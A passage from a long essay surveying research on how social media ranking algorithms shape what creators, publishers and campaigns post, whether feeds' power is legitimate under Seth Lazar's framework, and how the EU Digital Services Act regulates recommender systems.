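There is plenty of evidence that creators and organisations change what they make to suit a feed, but studies often don't distinguish between three ways of doing so. Many TikTok creators say "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide". One may be adapting to an incentive, because she believes that software hides videos containing the usual words. Another may only be sharing a practice she picked up from videos she likes. A third may be following a norm, because she thinks decent people avoid the usual words and disapproves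 of creators who use them. The first should stop saying "unalive" if she learns that the software doesn't hide those videos, but the third may continue.

### Stories about the algorithm

Because TikTok keeps its ranking weights secret, people rely on folk theories about the feed. Some users believe, for instance, that TikTok suppresses videos by people of their race, sexuality or body type. Such beliefs are sometimes right. In 2019 the German website Netzpolitik reported that moderators had limited the reach of videos by disabled, fat and LGBTQ users. TikTok said that this had been a temporary and misguided attempt to prevent bullying.

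Sophie Bishop, who did fieldwork among beauty vloggers on YouTube, used the term "algorithmic gossip" in a 2019 article for the knowledge that creators share about the platform's algorithm. The vloggers couldn't inspect the software, so they compared experiences and settled on an explanation their peers accepted, whether or not it was technically right.

Viewers have less at stake than creators. *Theorizing stories about algorithms* (Schellewald, 2022) draws on six months of observing TikTok and interviews with 30 young adults in Britain. They used the app mostly to scroll when they were bored, tired or stressed, and one of them felt that the algorithm knew her "pretty well". They also saw videos about the feed itself. Some began "if you see this" and made viewers think about how closely the app was watching them. Others, known as "TikTok rest areas", drew attention to how addictive scrolling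 can be. Schellewald argues that such stories remind people that the algorithm is there but don't teach them how it works.

In *When Stories Turn Institutional* (2024), Dragoș Obreja studied how such stories gain authority. He collected 286 written survey answers from Romanian TikTok users and then interviewed 45 users. He drew on the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who argued in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966) that shared experiences settle into a common stock of knowledge, which newcomers then receive as fact. For example, a woman might argue with a friend about the church and then see several religious videos. She mentions it, others recall similar coincidences, and soon everyone in the group, even members who have never noticed such a coincidence, takes it as fact that TikTok profiles people's beliefs.

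In Obreja's interviews, people repeatedly linked the algorithm to political profiling, an abundance of moral content and education. He concludes that people understand the algorithm through institutions and come to accept those institutions in their feeds. This is evidence that private guesses can become shared interpretations. But the institutions in these stories are mostly older ones, such as politics, religion and schooling. Someone can believe that TikTok profiles her politics without thinking that she or anyone else ought to behave differently as a result. Such interviews also can't show how common a belief is.

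Some folk theories lead users to expect things of one another, whether or not the theories are right. Viewers often leave a comment "for the algorithm", believing it will help a creator they like, and urge other fans to do the same. People also tell each other not to reply to provocative posts because they believe replies spread them.

### Words that avoid the software

Creators use "algospeak", coded language meant to get past automated moderation. They write "seggs" for "sex" and "le dollar bean" for "lesbian", and use a corn emoji for "porn". Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that the codes keep changing because TikTok's software soon learns a new spelling and people move on to other words, images or gestures.

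The 19 creators whom Klug's team interviewed in the summer of 2022 had mostly learned what TikTok allowed by trial and error, by reading the guidelines or by watching other creators. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, had lost a video in which she wrote "harassment" and found that videos with the word partly censored stayed up. Others whispered certain words. Some added "fake body" to the caption of a video in which they wore little, hoping the software would not mistake it for nudity. The team found these creators by searching TikTok for coded words, so the interviews cannot show how many creators use them.

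These creators were mainly adapting to an incentive. Many thought the moderation was unfair and used codes to get round it. But they were often guessing at what would trigger it. One creator who discussed abortion openly was surprised that others felt they needed a code for it. Copying other people's precautions is sensible when a rule is secret, but it can spread a practice far beyond the cases in which the software would have acted.

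The practice has also spread to places where TikTok has no power over what people write. The linguist Adam Aleksic, author of *Algospeak* (2025), has described school pupils writing essays about Hamlet "unaliving" himself, although no software would have hidden their essays for saying "suicide". The pupils may only have picked up the word, but a pupil who finds "suicide" too harsh to write has perhaps acquired a norm about how to speak of death. iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store* reports that algospeak is changing journalism too. This matters more for a newsroom than for a pupil, because guidance for journalists on reporting suicide generally asks for plain and careful wording.

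### Learning to express outrage

The strongest evidence that feedback changes what people post comes from Twitter. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) draws on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about an airline's rough treatment of a passenger. The researchers trained software on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, defined as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

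The researchers then tested whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage on the next, allowing for how much each person usually tweeted, their recent outrage and the feedback on their other tweets. When feedback on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day, or about one extra outraged tweet for someone who posts 40 a day. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

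People whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own politics. They also responded less to likes and shares. Brady and colleagues suggest that people who can see from their newsfeeds that outrage is normal have less need to learn it from feedback. But the researchers acknowledge that angry people may also choose more extreme networks.

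Two experiments with 120 people each avoided that problem. Participants scrolled through 12 real tweets on a simulated network. For one group, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the other none did. Each person then spent 30 rounds choosing whether to post an outraged or a neutral tweet, trying to win as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, people who had seen the outraged tweets were about five times as likely to begin with an outraged tweet as with a neutral one, and most of the others began with a neutral one. Outrage earned more likes on average in both groups, and both groups chose it more often as the rounds went on. The group that had seen no outraged tweets learned faster from the likes.

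The researchers call the effect of the 12 tweets "norm learning". Bicchieri's stricter definition also requires people to believe that others think they ought to conform. The participants had instructions to work out what their network liked and a reason to please it, so the experiment shows them copying a practice and following a reward. It can't show that anyone felt obliged to be outraged. The study also measured outrage in text, not the emotion itself, so people may have expressed more anger than they felt.

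The team also did not change how Twitter ranked tweets. The likes came from other people, although ranking affects how many people see a tweet and can therefore like it. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts. Together, the two findings suggest that people could learn to write angrily because of ranking, but neither study tested whether changing the ranking changed what people wrote.

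Attention also affects how much people post. Srinivasan (2023) used two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok to compare people's output before and after one of their posts went viral. Because going viral is partly luck, this comparison helps separate the effect of attention from that of talent or effort. People more than doubled their rate of posting for a month after going viral. Most of them were not paid, so attention itself seems to have been the reward.

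*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni et al., 2026) uses an experiment in which Twitter showed some users' posts to more people, which on average brought them more engagement. Users' responses varied widely, so a company could use its ranking to encourage more posting, but it would get much more from some users than from others. Posting more is also different from following a standard, since someone who has had one viral post may double her output without changing her idea of a good post.

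### How publishers came to resemble one another

Organisations can learn from feedback too, but they also watch their competitors, hire from the same professions and depend on the same companies. In a 1983 article, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called the tendency of organisations in the same position to grow alike "isomorphism" and described three pressures that cause it. Coercive pressure makes an organisation conform to the demands of another that it depends on. Mimetic pressure leads an organisation that is unsure what to do to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professional training and shared ideas of good work.

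In *Isomorphism through algorithms*, Robyn Caplan and danah boyd apply this theory to news publishers and Facebook. In 2013 Facebook's ranking favoured stories with many likes and comments. BuzzFeed and Upworthy did well with headlines that told readers how to feel and stories that were easy to share. By October, Facebook was sending over 170% more traffic to media sites than a year earlier, including 855% more to BuzzFeed and 1,081% more to Bleacher Report, a sports site.

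In August 2014 Facebook announced that it would demote "clickbait" by taking account of how long people spent reading an article after clicking on it. Caplan and boyd report that Upworthy's traffic from Facebook fell by 46% over two months. Upworthy's co-founder Eli Pariser said that it was moving towards Facebook's focus on "engaged time", and the company changed how it measured its own success. This went further than rewriting headlines, because Upworthy's staff could now judge a story a failure by a standard that their company had taken from Facebook.

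Other publishers copied the successful ones. In a 2014 report on innovation, the New York Times cited BuzzFeed, ESPN and Quartz as companies that used audience data well. In 2016 Tribune Publishing, which owned the Chicago Tribune, renamed itself "tronc" and promised to use machine learning. Caplan and boyd suspect that changes like these had as much to do with looking modern as with working better. Journalists came under pressure to learn to code, promote their work on social media and use numbers to show their value to employers.

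Caplan and boyd use published reports to trace a plausible sequence of events, but they do not measure whether publishers became more alike. Their strongest examples are publishers that changed, and they acknowledge that others responded less. They also say nobody knows how much of the change in journalists' work came from Facebook, because search engines, advertising and audience-measuring software were changing newsrooms at the same time.

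Their argument also partly supports the view that companies govern and feeds are their tools. They compare the algorithm to a bureaucracy's administrative machinery and think the algorithm's power lies in the values and economic interests built into it. But neither Facebook nor publishers fully controlled what happened, since Facebook revised its ranking partly because publishers had learned to exploit the previous version.

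### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook said in January 2018 that changing its feed to favour posts from friends and family would promote "meaningful social interactions". In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported the new weights for each kind of response, from documents Frances Haugen had disclosed. An emoji reaction still counted as five likes, as did a simple share, while a substantial comment counted as 30. Friendly conversations and arguments therefore both scored well.

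According to the documents, political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards negative posts. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Some parties feared that the pressure was also affecting their policy positions. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, also complained to Facebook, writing that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". In response to the Journal's reporting, Facebook said that any ranking system can promote some objectionable material and that it had staff working to reduce the harm.

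The parties' account would be stronger if researchers had counted their posts before and after the change, because a party has an obvious reason to blame Facebook for its own attacks on opponents. Still, telling Facebook that 80% of its posts are negative reflects poorly on the party itself, and BuzzFeed, in a different industry, made a similar complaint.

If the parties were telling the truth, Facebook's ranking strongly influenced how they campaigned without changing their norms. They adapted to its incentives while still believing that campaigns ought to be more positive. They warned that the ranking might eventually change their norms too, if voters and new campaign staff came to expect parties to attack their opponents.

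### Chinese agencies that turn guesses into rules

The clearest case of beliefs about an algorithm becoming obligations comes from live-streaming in China. Streamers sing, dance or chat, and earn most of their income from viewers' tips. Many sign with agencies called multi-channel networks, which provide training, equipment and studios in return for a share of their earnings. For *Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (2025), Xiao, Chen and colleagues observed three agencies in Beijing and Changsha over nine months in 2023 and interviewed 24 streamers, seven former streamers and 13 agency staff.

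The staff admitted to one another that they could not predict whom the algorithm would favour. One manager called the process "highly random". His agency recruited many attractive newcomers, gave them some equipment, and later spent more only on those who succeeded.

The staff, however, told the streamers that the algorithm was a fair judge that rewarded effort, and gave them precise instructions for doing well. Streamers were to go live at least three times a week. The staff said the algorithm would not recommend a stream shorter than 40 minutes and would mark down anyone who did not seem excited in the first five minutes. One agency barred streamers from wearing the same outfit twice in two weeks. At another, streamers who worked from home had to send a manager a link to their stream, and they received a warning if the lighting, camera or background fell short.

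These instructions are rules in the sense of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, since the agency sets them, its managers watch for violations and the warning is the "or else". The rules are about doing well in an algorithm's ranking, but the agency enforces them, so it could keep warning people about their lighting even if lighting had no effect on the ranking.

Some streamers also came to judge themselves by the agency's standards, so that a guess about ranking became a view of how a good streamer should behave. One man said that nobody had forced him to improve his make-up, but that he would have felt "lazy or unprofessional" if he had not. Another smiled through exhaustion in case that was the day the algorithm promoted him. An agency executive said that streamers who believe in the algorithm work hard without other incentives or strict management. Xiao and colleagues avoid calling the agencies'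 explanations folk theories, because managers designed the explanations to direct other people's work.

The agencies profited from the belief even when streamers failed, because they rented out rooms and equipment. One agency offered a microphone for 4,000 yuan that sold elsewhere for about 2,500. A singer who reported a monthly income of 1,000 to 3,500 yuan paid nearly 3,000 a month for a private studio after moving out of a shared basement. A man spent 10,000 yuan on a camera because his agency said it would improve his ranking. When nothing changed, the agency suggested better make-up or a new background.

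Some streamers doubted the agency's account after months of effort without results, but followed its advice anyway because stopping would have wasted their earlier effort. Others left, sometimes after trying another agency or working alone. The penalty for leaving was only about a month's pay, but many had few other prospects. One woman compared streaming with exhausting work in electronics factories and with driving or delivery jobs, which were mostly for men and required an expensive rented vehicle.

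The study has some limits. The agencies helped the researchers find people to interview, which may have made some streamers cautious, although the former streamers had less reason to be. One member of the team had also written reports for agencies. Half of the 24 current streamers worked on Laifeng, and only six on Douyin. Short-video creators who have no agency may escape this kind of control. But the streamers' experience shows how agencies can base their orders on a feed that gives none itself.

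### Newsrooms, record labels and campaigns on TikTok

Organisations have adapted to TikTok in some of the ways they adapted to Facebook. In *How Publishers Are Learning to Create and Distribute News on TikTok* (2022), Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute found that about half of the leading publishers in more than 40 countries posted there regularly, and that many had joined in the previous year. Most wanted to reach younger people. Others stayed away because they distrusted the app's Chinese ownership or saw little money in posting there. TikTok sent few readers to publishers' websites, so they depended on it much less than they had on Facebook. Pressure to imitate other publishers therefore probably explains more of the rush to join than coercion does.

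Music companies have a more direct interest, because people who hear a song in a video may go on to stream it. In May 2022 the American singer Halsey said that her label would not release a song she loved unless they could "fake a viral moment on TikTok". The label released it the following month. If Halsey's account is right, the label, like the Chinese agencies but on a smaller scale, turned a guess about what the feed promotes into a condition for an artist.

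Election campaigns have also moved onto TikTok, and they can want its audience without approving of the app. Joe Biden's campaign opened an account in February 2024 and kept posting after he signed the law that could have banned the app. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban it as president, joined that June. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate in Romania's 2024 presidential election, gained far more from TikTok, according to Madalina Botan, a researcher on digital media. He used its viral mechanisms to spread nationalist and anti-Western messages, particularly to Romanians living abroad. His unexpected win in the first round would give other parties a reason to imitate him, but it is not evidence that they now see such messages as proper campaigning.

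### Watching the numbers and ignoring them

Organisations sometimes adopt a measure for show and work as before, which sociologists call decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977 as a way for organisations to look legitimate without disrupting their work. In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared American web newsrooms and criminal courts and found decoupling in both. The newsrooms' software showed in real time how many people were reading each story, and the courts' software estimated defendants' risk of reoffending. Managers praised the tools, but many journalists and lawyers dragged their feet, manipulated the numbers or openly criticised the tools.

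*Metrics at Work* (2020) compares a newsroom in New York with one in Paris that used the same traffic software. In New York, editors followed the figures closely while writers mostly kept their distance. Journalists in Paris criticised the figures more but also worried about them more, because they saw clicks as a sign of their own importance to the public. If software alone set norms, the two newsrooms should have responded more similarly.

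Christin's findings suggest that an organisation can buy the tools and hire an audience team without changing its values. They don't refute Caplan and boyd, because her journalists worked for publications that could keep some independence, whereas Upworthy depended heavily on Facebook for readers. Her New York writers had the measure on their screens but did not let it govern their work, while the doubting streamers in China obeyed the agency's advice even though they no longer believed in it. A researcher who studied only what these people did, or only what they said they believed, would have misread one of the two groups.

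Viewers also resist. In a pilot study, *Taming TikTok* (2025), Dai, Hajiyeva and colleagues interviewed ten users of colour, who had often met discriminatory videos. Many of them tried to retrain their feeds by choosing carefully what to engage with, pressing "Not Interested" or resetting the algorithm. Knowing about the algorithm doesn't necessarily turn people against it. Obreja surveyed 329 Romanian students for *Bridging awareness and resistance* (2024) and linked greater awareness of the algorithm to more positive attitudes towards algorithms. Someone who retrains a feed is still using the signals that TikTok has chosen to recognise, but she treats the feed as something to manage rather than as an authority on what she should watch.

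Some creators make a living from the feed without accepting its ranking as a measure of quality. Ashley Mears, in *Bringing Bourdieu to a Content Farm* (2023), studied a company that mass-produced videos to go viral on Facebook and other services, and interviewed 60 creators. Their videos paid very well but had little prestige. Mears proposes that status tends to fall as reach grows, so creators who pursue the largest possible audience risk their standing. These creators had learned what the feed rewarded and kept making it for the money, but if the feed had set their norms, the people with the biggest audiences should have been the most admired.

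## What would make a feed's power legitimate?

Power can be effective without being legitimate, meaning rightly held and used. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida argue that algorithms lack authorisation and accountability, the two main sources of legitimacy in a democracy. People authorise a power when they decide, usually by voting, who should hold it. The holder is accountable if she has to explain how she uses it and can lose it for using it badly. A mayor has both, because voters elect her and can remove her, and auditors check her spending. TikTok's users did not choose the people who set the ranking weights, and they cannot inspect the weights or dismiss anyone over them.

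The three scholars say that algorithms gain legitimacy from the good results people expect of them, without the burdens of democratic decision-making. They don't trust companies to regulate themselves and want public bodies, companies and citizens to share oversight, across borders where necessary.

Calling a feed an institution isn't enough to show that its power needs democratic support. Families and churches are institutions too, yet few people think that voters should choose parents or approve sermons. The Australia-based philosopher Seth Lazar offers a reason why a feed's power in particular needs that support.

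### Lazar's three questions

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) examines the relationships people now conduct through software, on social media, shopping sites and elsewhere. The companies behind the software have power over its users, and they also affect the power users have over one another, for example by making harassment easy or difficult. Lazar doesn't want to abolish this power, because people gain too much from the services and somebody has to design them. But he thinks the companies have to justify it, and that showing more benefit than harm is not enough.

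Lazar asks what power is for, how its holders use it and who has the right to it. A ruler can pass one of these tests and fail another. His subjects are still at his mercy if he makes good decisions but nothing obliges him to, and he is still an autocrat if he follows strict rules but appointed himself. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. He thinks its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it lacks authority to govern because Meta created it unilaterally.

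These tests rest on the values of liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination. Relational equality means that nobody stands over others as a ruler over subjects. Collective self-determination is a group's ability to shape the terms on which its members live together.

Most theories of political authority concern the state's right to make laws and punish people who break them. Lazar tests them with an imaginary virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden action impossible. Residents cannot steal, so they need no law against theft and no police. They could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide which actions are possible. Lazar concludes that authority is about the right to govern, with or without threats.

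He also thinks law has two "accidental virtues" that software lacks. A criminal law can't guide people who have never heard of it, so a government has to publish it, and people can then criticise it or break it openly. Software can work without being published, so its designers would have to add publicity and room for resistance on purpose.

Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, replies that law can work silently too. Well into the 1880s, American law kept many married women from holding property in their own names by defining a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person, without having to forbid anything. This weakens the claim that feeds are a wholly new kind of power, but Lazar's three questions still apply.

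### Applying the tests to the For You feed

In a companion essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar argues that a platform should serve people's interests in communicating, which include forming accurate beliefs, organising together and being entertained. He thinks it should also distribute attention fairly. For speakers, he borrows a principle that the philosopher John Rawls applied to jobs: people with similar talent who make similar efforts should have similar chances, whatever their background.

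TikTok does fairly well on part of this test. The company says that follower count is not a direct factor in ranking, so a newcomer can find an audience. Rawls's principle concerns chances more than results, so a very unequal distribution of plays doesn't by itself violate it, but moderators did violate it when they limited videos by disabled, fat and LGBTQ users. Lazar also rejects maximising engagement as an aim, and TikTok's weights reward viewing time. But viewing time is some evidence that people are entertained, so the feed doesn't fail outright.

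It is harder to say who has the right to rank TikTok's feed. Users accept its terms of service, and Lazar allows that joining a platform with known and reasonable rules gives its owner some authority, but the ranking weights are not known. In the United States, elected legislators decided that ByteDance should not control the feed, but they didn't give the new owners a mandate to rank it. Congress also couldn't authorise anyone to govern TikTok's users in Brazil or Indonesia.

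For the question of how power is used, Lazar sets five standards. TikTok's published guidelines meet them better than its ranking does.

| Standard | Published guidelines | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship: people can influence the rules | Users can read and criticise them, but the company decides | Users can't criticise particular weights |
| Transparency: people can see how the rules work | In part | General factors only |
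| Consistency: like cases get like treatment | Outsiders can compare some decisions | Outsiders can't check, and staff have promoted chosen videos |
| Accountability: someone answers for mistakes | Creators can appeal against a removal | Creators can't appeal against a low score |
| Resistibility: people can oppose the power | Users can protest or evade the rules | Users can retrain a feed, but a protest video needs the feed to spread |

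People can resist software more than Lazar's account suggests. Jørgensen notes that during the Chinese protests of 2022, people got past online censorship by posting long blocks of text that repeated the characters for "good", "yes" and "correct". TikTok creators who write "unalive" also evade software, but evasion seldom forces a company to explain itself.

Creators also need not have a right to appeal a low score. Lazar thinks individuals need a hearing when a company suspends or bans them, but that oversight of ranking should examine its effects on everyone. An appeal by one creator with 300 plays would reveal little, but an audit could show whether creators from one group regularly get fewer plays than others with similar videos.

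All of this assumes that ranking is governing, and Lazar's distinction leaves room for doubt. He says software that blocks copyright infringement governs, because it implements a norm, while targeted advertising merely influences people. Ranking by predicted viewing time looks more like advertising. Lazar nonetheless counts ranking as governing because it shapes relations among users, including who gets heard. That test seems too broad on its own, since a literary prize also affects which writers get heard.

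Lazar's account of stakes helps separate the two. He looks at how important the affected interests are, how many areas of life the power reaches and how few people control it. A creator who lives on her TikTok income is therefore subject to much more power than a writer who misses a prize, and more than someone who watches videos on the bus.

### The case that no political legitimacy is needed

A bookshop owner doesn't need a mandate from the town to decide which books go on the front table, because customers can go elsewhere and authors have no right to a place there. Defenders of platform companies can say the same of a feed, because it is a private product that people choose, and they can delete the app in seconds.

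They can add that ranking is editorial judgement. A newspaper's front page also directs attention, and its editor answers to the owner and the readers. If the public had to authorise the front page, politicians would soon be editing the newspaper. Companies made a legal version of this argument in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case. *First Amendment Governance* recounts their claim that state laws on moderation violated their freedom of expression.

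Lazar concedes much of this. A company that removes a speaker's post only stops helping her reach an audience, which is usually a lesser wrong than interfering with her, as a state does when it jails her. He also sees states as the biggest threat to fair communication. If democracies routinely controlled ranking, authoritarian governments could claim the same power, and private companies would be less able to resist them.

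He is less convinced that the freedom to leave makes a feed's power legitimate. A person who quits a network alone loses access to it without changing it, as the students who wanted everyone to give up TikTok together seem to have understood. A user's consent can't cover harm to people who never joined. A user's choice between two badly run services doesn't give either of them a right to govern.

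A defender could answer that pubs also cause problems for people who don't drink, and that the remedy is to license pubs, not to elect their landlords. Lazar responds that regulating a company still leaves it governing its users. He acknowledges that how much this matters depends on how large a part the service plays in their lives. For a video app that most people use for entertainment, the comparison with pubs is strong, and it supports accountability more clearly than it supports elections.

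Lazar answers the editorial defence by saying that someone who governs others cannot call his principles of government mere self-expression. This reply assumes that ranking is governing, which the defender denies. It seems better to accept the comparison with editors and hold companies to it. Editors know what is on the front page, put their names to the newspaper and have to defend their choices. A company that claims an editor's freedom should at least be able to say what it promotes and why. TikTok did not label the videos that its staff had pushed into people's feeds.

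To limit the risk of state control, Lazar separates the mandate from daily decisions. An elected government could set broad aims, as Britain does for the BBC, and leave operations to an independent body. Or private companies could carry out such a mandate, if new rules stopped them from profiting from engagement and surveillance. Until then, he accepts that a company that sincerely pursues fair communication can have temporary authority, because it is competent and nobody better is available.

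### A public broadcaster builds a recommender

*Democratic Algorithms* (Poechhacker, 2024) describes a German public broadcaster's attempt to build a recommender system for its new video-on-demand service. Poechhacker, a sociologist, was both a member of the team and an observer from spring 2016 to summer 2017. German law required the broadcaster to offer a broad, neutral and objective selection of information, so the team wanted recommendations that were diverse as well as appealing.

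They first had to decide what "diverse" meant. It could mean offering viewers varied programmes or getting them to watch varied programmes, which is more paternalistic. Theories of democracy also implied different designs. The system should give viewers the context to understand an argument if democracy depends on reasoned agreement, but show them the sharpest opposing view if it depends on open conflict. The legal mandate did not specify which of these to follow.

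One idea was to add noise by lowering the confidence given to observations of what viewers did. The team thought this would produce worse predictions and hence more surprising recommendations. During training, the software squares the gap between each prediction and what the viewer did, then multiplies the result by a number that expresses confidence in the observation. Suppose the software predicts 0.6 for a programme that a viewer watched, which counts as 1. The gap is 0.4, so at a confidence of 1 the penalty is 0.16. At a confidence of 0.25 it is only 0.04, so training does less to correct the error.

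However, the surprises would have been random, and nobody could have controlled which programmes a viewer saw together. An online editor told the researchers that diversity mattered but that "it should not be that diverse". Editors recognised a good mixture from experience and examples, but the team could not turn that knowledge into a formula.

The broadcaster's archive also kept its established ways of describing programmes, although the recommender needed different data. Poechhacker thinks the archive could not have changed its practices without greatly changing the editors' work. He treats its refusal as evidence that an algorithm's power depends on the organisation around it.

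He concludes that involving ethicists or social scientists only during a system's design is not enough, because the system keeps recalculating its model from viewers' behaviour. Recommendations that are diverse in March may not be diverse in June. He proposes a permanent department to monitor the recommendations.

His account of one project can't show whether a public recommender serves viewers better than a commercial one, but it does show that a democratic mandate leaves many ranking decisions open. Public broadcasters still face these decisions. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, tested techniques for balancing engagement with public value at ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster. Viewers may accept some help with diversity. Conference notes on snurb.info describe a survey in which recommenders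 based on diversity and on popularity had the most support. The notes also mention a worry that some people would find diversity-based recommenders patronising.

### Letting users choose the ranking

If the problem is that a company decides what each person sees, one remedy is to let each person decide, as Bluesky does with its user-built feeds. De Seta and Friedman report that one of these feeds shows every reply containing a particular swear word, in several languages. Threads, Meta's rival service, has added custom feeds that are easier to make but less transparent.

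Letting users build feeds and choose among them gives them some say in the ranking rules. It also makes a ranking easier to leave, because they can change feeds without losing their contacts. But anyone who follows another user's feed depends on its builder, who might change the rules without asking. Many people may also never choose a feed. Most of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on the default feed, perhaps because they preferred it or had never looked at the setting.

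Independent ranking services, often called middleware, would go further by letting outside organisations rank the posts on an existing platform. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power*, an opinion essay, defends a "freedom of attention" that such services could protect, and blames advertising for feeds that serve companies more than users. The trial by Stray and colleagues suggests that outside rankings can slightly reduce political hostility, but it tested rankings designed by researchers, not a market in which users choose. Middleware for TikTok's phone app would need the company's cooperation or a law.

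Lazar doubts that more consumer choice would solve problems that people create together. He imagines a thousand people each pouring a litre of water into a tank where a man is trapped, together enough to drown him. Each adds very little, and whoever built the tank is responsible for combining their contributions. Likes on an insulting post can add up in the same way. A viewer can choose a feed that filters out the insults, but their target still receives them.

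Companies could also ask people what they want instead of inferring it from what they watch. Lazar suggests that a language model could do this by asking why a viewer disliked a video and then searching for something better. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues gives the general idea some support, though people may ask for posts they already agree with. The company would still decide how much a viewer's request counts when she watches something else.

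### Votes, panels and published weights

Letting users take part in decisions is the most direct answer to the lack of authorisation, but Facebook's attempt went badly. In 2012 the company let users vote on changes to its policies, including a proposal to end such votes. About 669,000 people took part, and 88% of them opposed the changes. The result was binding only if 30% of users (roughly 300 million people) voted, so Facebook went ahead with the changes and abolished the votes.

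Lazar warns of "participation theater", in which a company advertises its democratic intentions but controls the agenda and what happens afterwards. A randomly selected panel would not depend on high turnout, because a few hundred people could study the subject on everyone's behalf. It would still need the power to choose its own questions and to make the company respond. A panel could reasonably decide whether finishing a video should count for more than sharing it, but it could not realistically approve every weekly adjustment to the feed.

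Publishing a feed's ranking weights would help with accountability. The ranking code that X released in 2023 gave a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, so one predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. Outsiders could then object that the ranking rewarded quarrels. But X did not release its trained models or the data behind them, so nobody outside could reproduce a user's feed.

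The usual objection to publishing a feed's weights is that it helps people game the system, for example by asking provocative questions to collect replies. But secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, and it favours organisations that can afford to experiment. Poechhacker argues that full transparency would redistribute power but not produce a stable result, because users, publishers and the company would keep adapting to one another. Publishing the main weights after a delay and giving independent auditors fuller access would reduce the risk of gaming. Ranking on signals that are hard to fake would also reduce it.

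A feed's weights show what the company rewards, but not how its service affects users. Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, propose measuring those effects directly, with public health as their model. Companies would run randomised trials of product changes and track mental health and social trust as well as growth. They could pursue profit up to the point where a change measurably harmed a population. TikTok already had the technical means for such trials when it withheld a safeguard from a tenth of its American users. The proposal would make evidence of harm a limit on the pursuit of engagement, whereas TikTok's staff wanted to balance harm against engagement. Such trials could still miss harms that spread between the groups, and somebody would have to decide which risks participants may face without knowing it.

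### Where the word "institution" matters

Most of these demands apply whether or not we call a feed an institution. A letting agency that bans pets owes its tenants a published rule and a fair hearing, whatever we call the agency. If TikTok governs creators, it likewise owes them reasons. Even the demand for some stability doesn't depend on the label. Lazar argues that someone who has built an audience in good faith has a legitimate interest in keeping access to it, and that a company shouldn't take this away on a whim.

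Whether people see the feed as the company's tool or as an institution affects what they try to change. Someone who sees a tool will want a better owner or stricter orders for the current one. But if the institution is the wider practice of ranking videos by engagement, which Instagram and YouTube share, a new owner for TikTok may change little, and common limits on every large service would make more sense than a sale.

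Jørgensen would start with the people who are governed and ask what options they need to avoid oppression, before asking who rules them. She points out that the uncoordinated actions of many people can leave some of them powerless even when no ruler has exceeded his authority. The Chinese streamers are a partial example, because publishing the ranking weights would not stop their agencies from enforcing their own rules. The streamers would also need protection from the agencies, such as fairer contracts or a union.

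## How regulators and courts treat feeds

Legislators and judges have to act before scholars agree on what a feed is, so every law or ruling about feeds rests on some assumption about them. That assumption affects who can complain, what they have to prove and what a regulator can make a company change. The European Union mostly treats a feed as a source of risk that the company has to manage. American courts have treated feeds as a company's speech, as neutral tools and as product features that might be badly designed. China treats them as a means of influencing the public and puts them under state supervision.

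### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, has applied in full since February 2024. Platform companies that use recommender systems, except small firms, must explain the systems' "main parameters" in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria, give reasons for their relative importance and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. They don't have to publish numerical weights. TikTok's statement that finishing a longer video counts for more than being in the same country as its creator is roughly the kind of explanation the Act requires.

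Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. TikTok has about 170 million such users, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). It added a feed without profiling in August 2023. People who choose it see videos that are popular where they live or around the world.

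The option of a non-profiled feed is of little use if the app keeps switching it off. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the apps. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice.

The Act's broadest duty is to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. At least once a year, a very large service must assess how its design, including its recommender system, might harm fundamental rights, elections, public health, children or people's mental well-being. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the ranking. Independent auditors check the service's compliance every year at the company's expense. The European Commission supervises the largest services and can fine a company up to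 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The company has to look for risks before anyone gets hurt, much as a factory owner has to look for hazards. The Commission has to show only that the company examined a risk badly or did too little about it, not that a particular video harmed a particular viewer or that anyone at the company meant harm. This lower burden matters in TikTok's case because there is little experimental evidence about how its feed affects viewers.

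### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, they cover addictive design and the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed shows someone more and more videos on one subject. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings.

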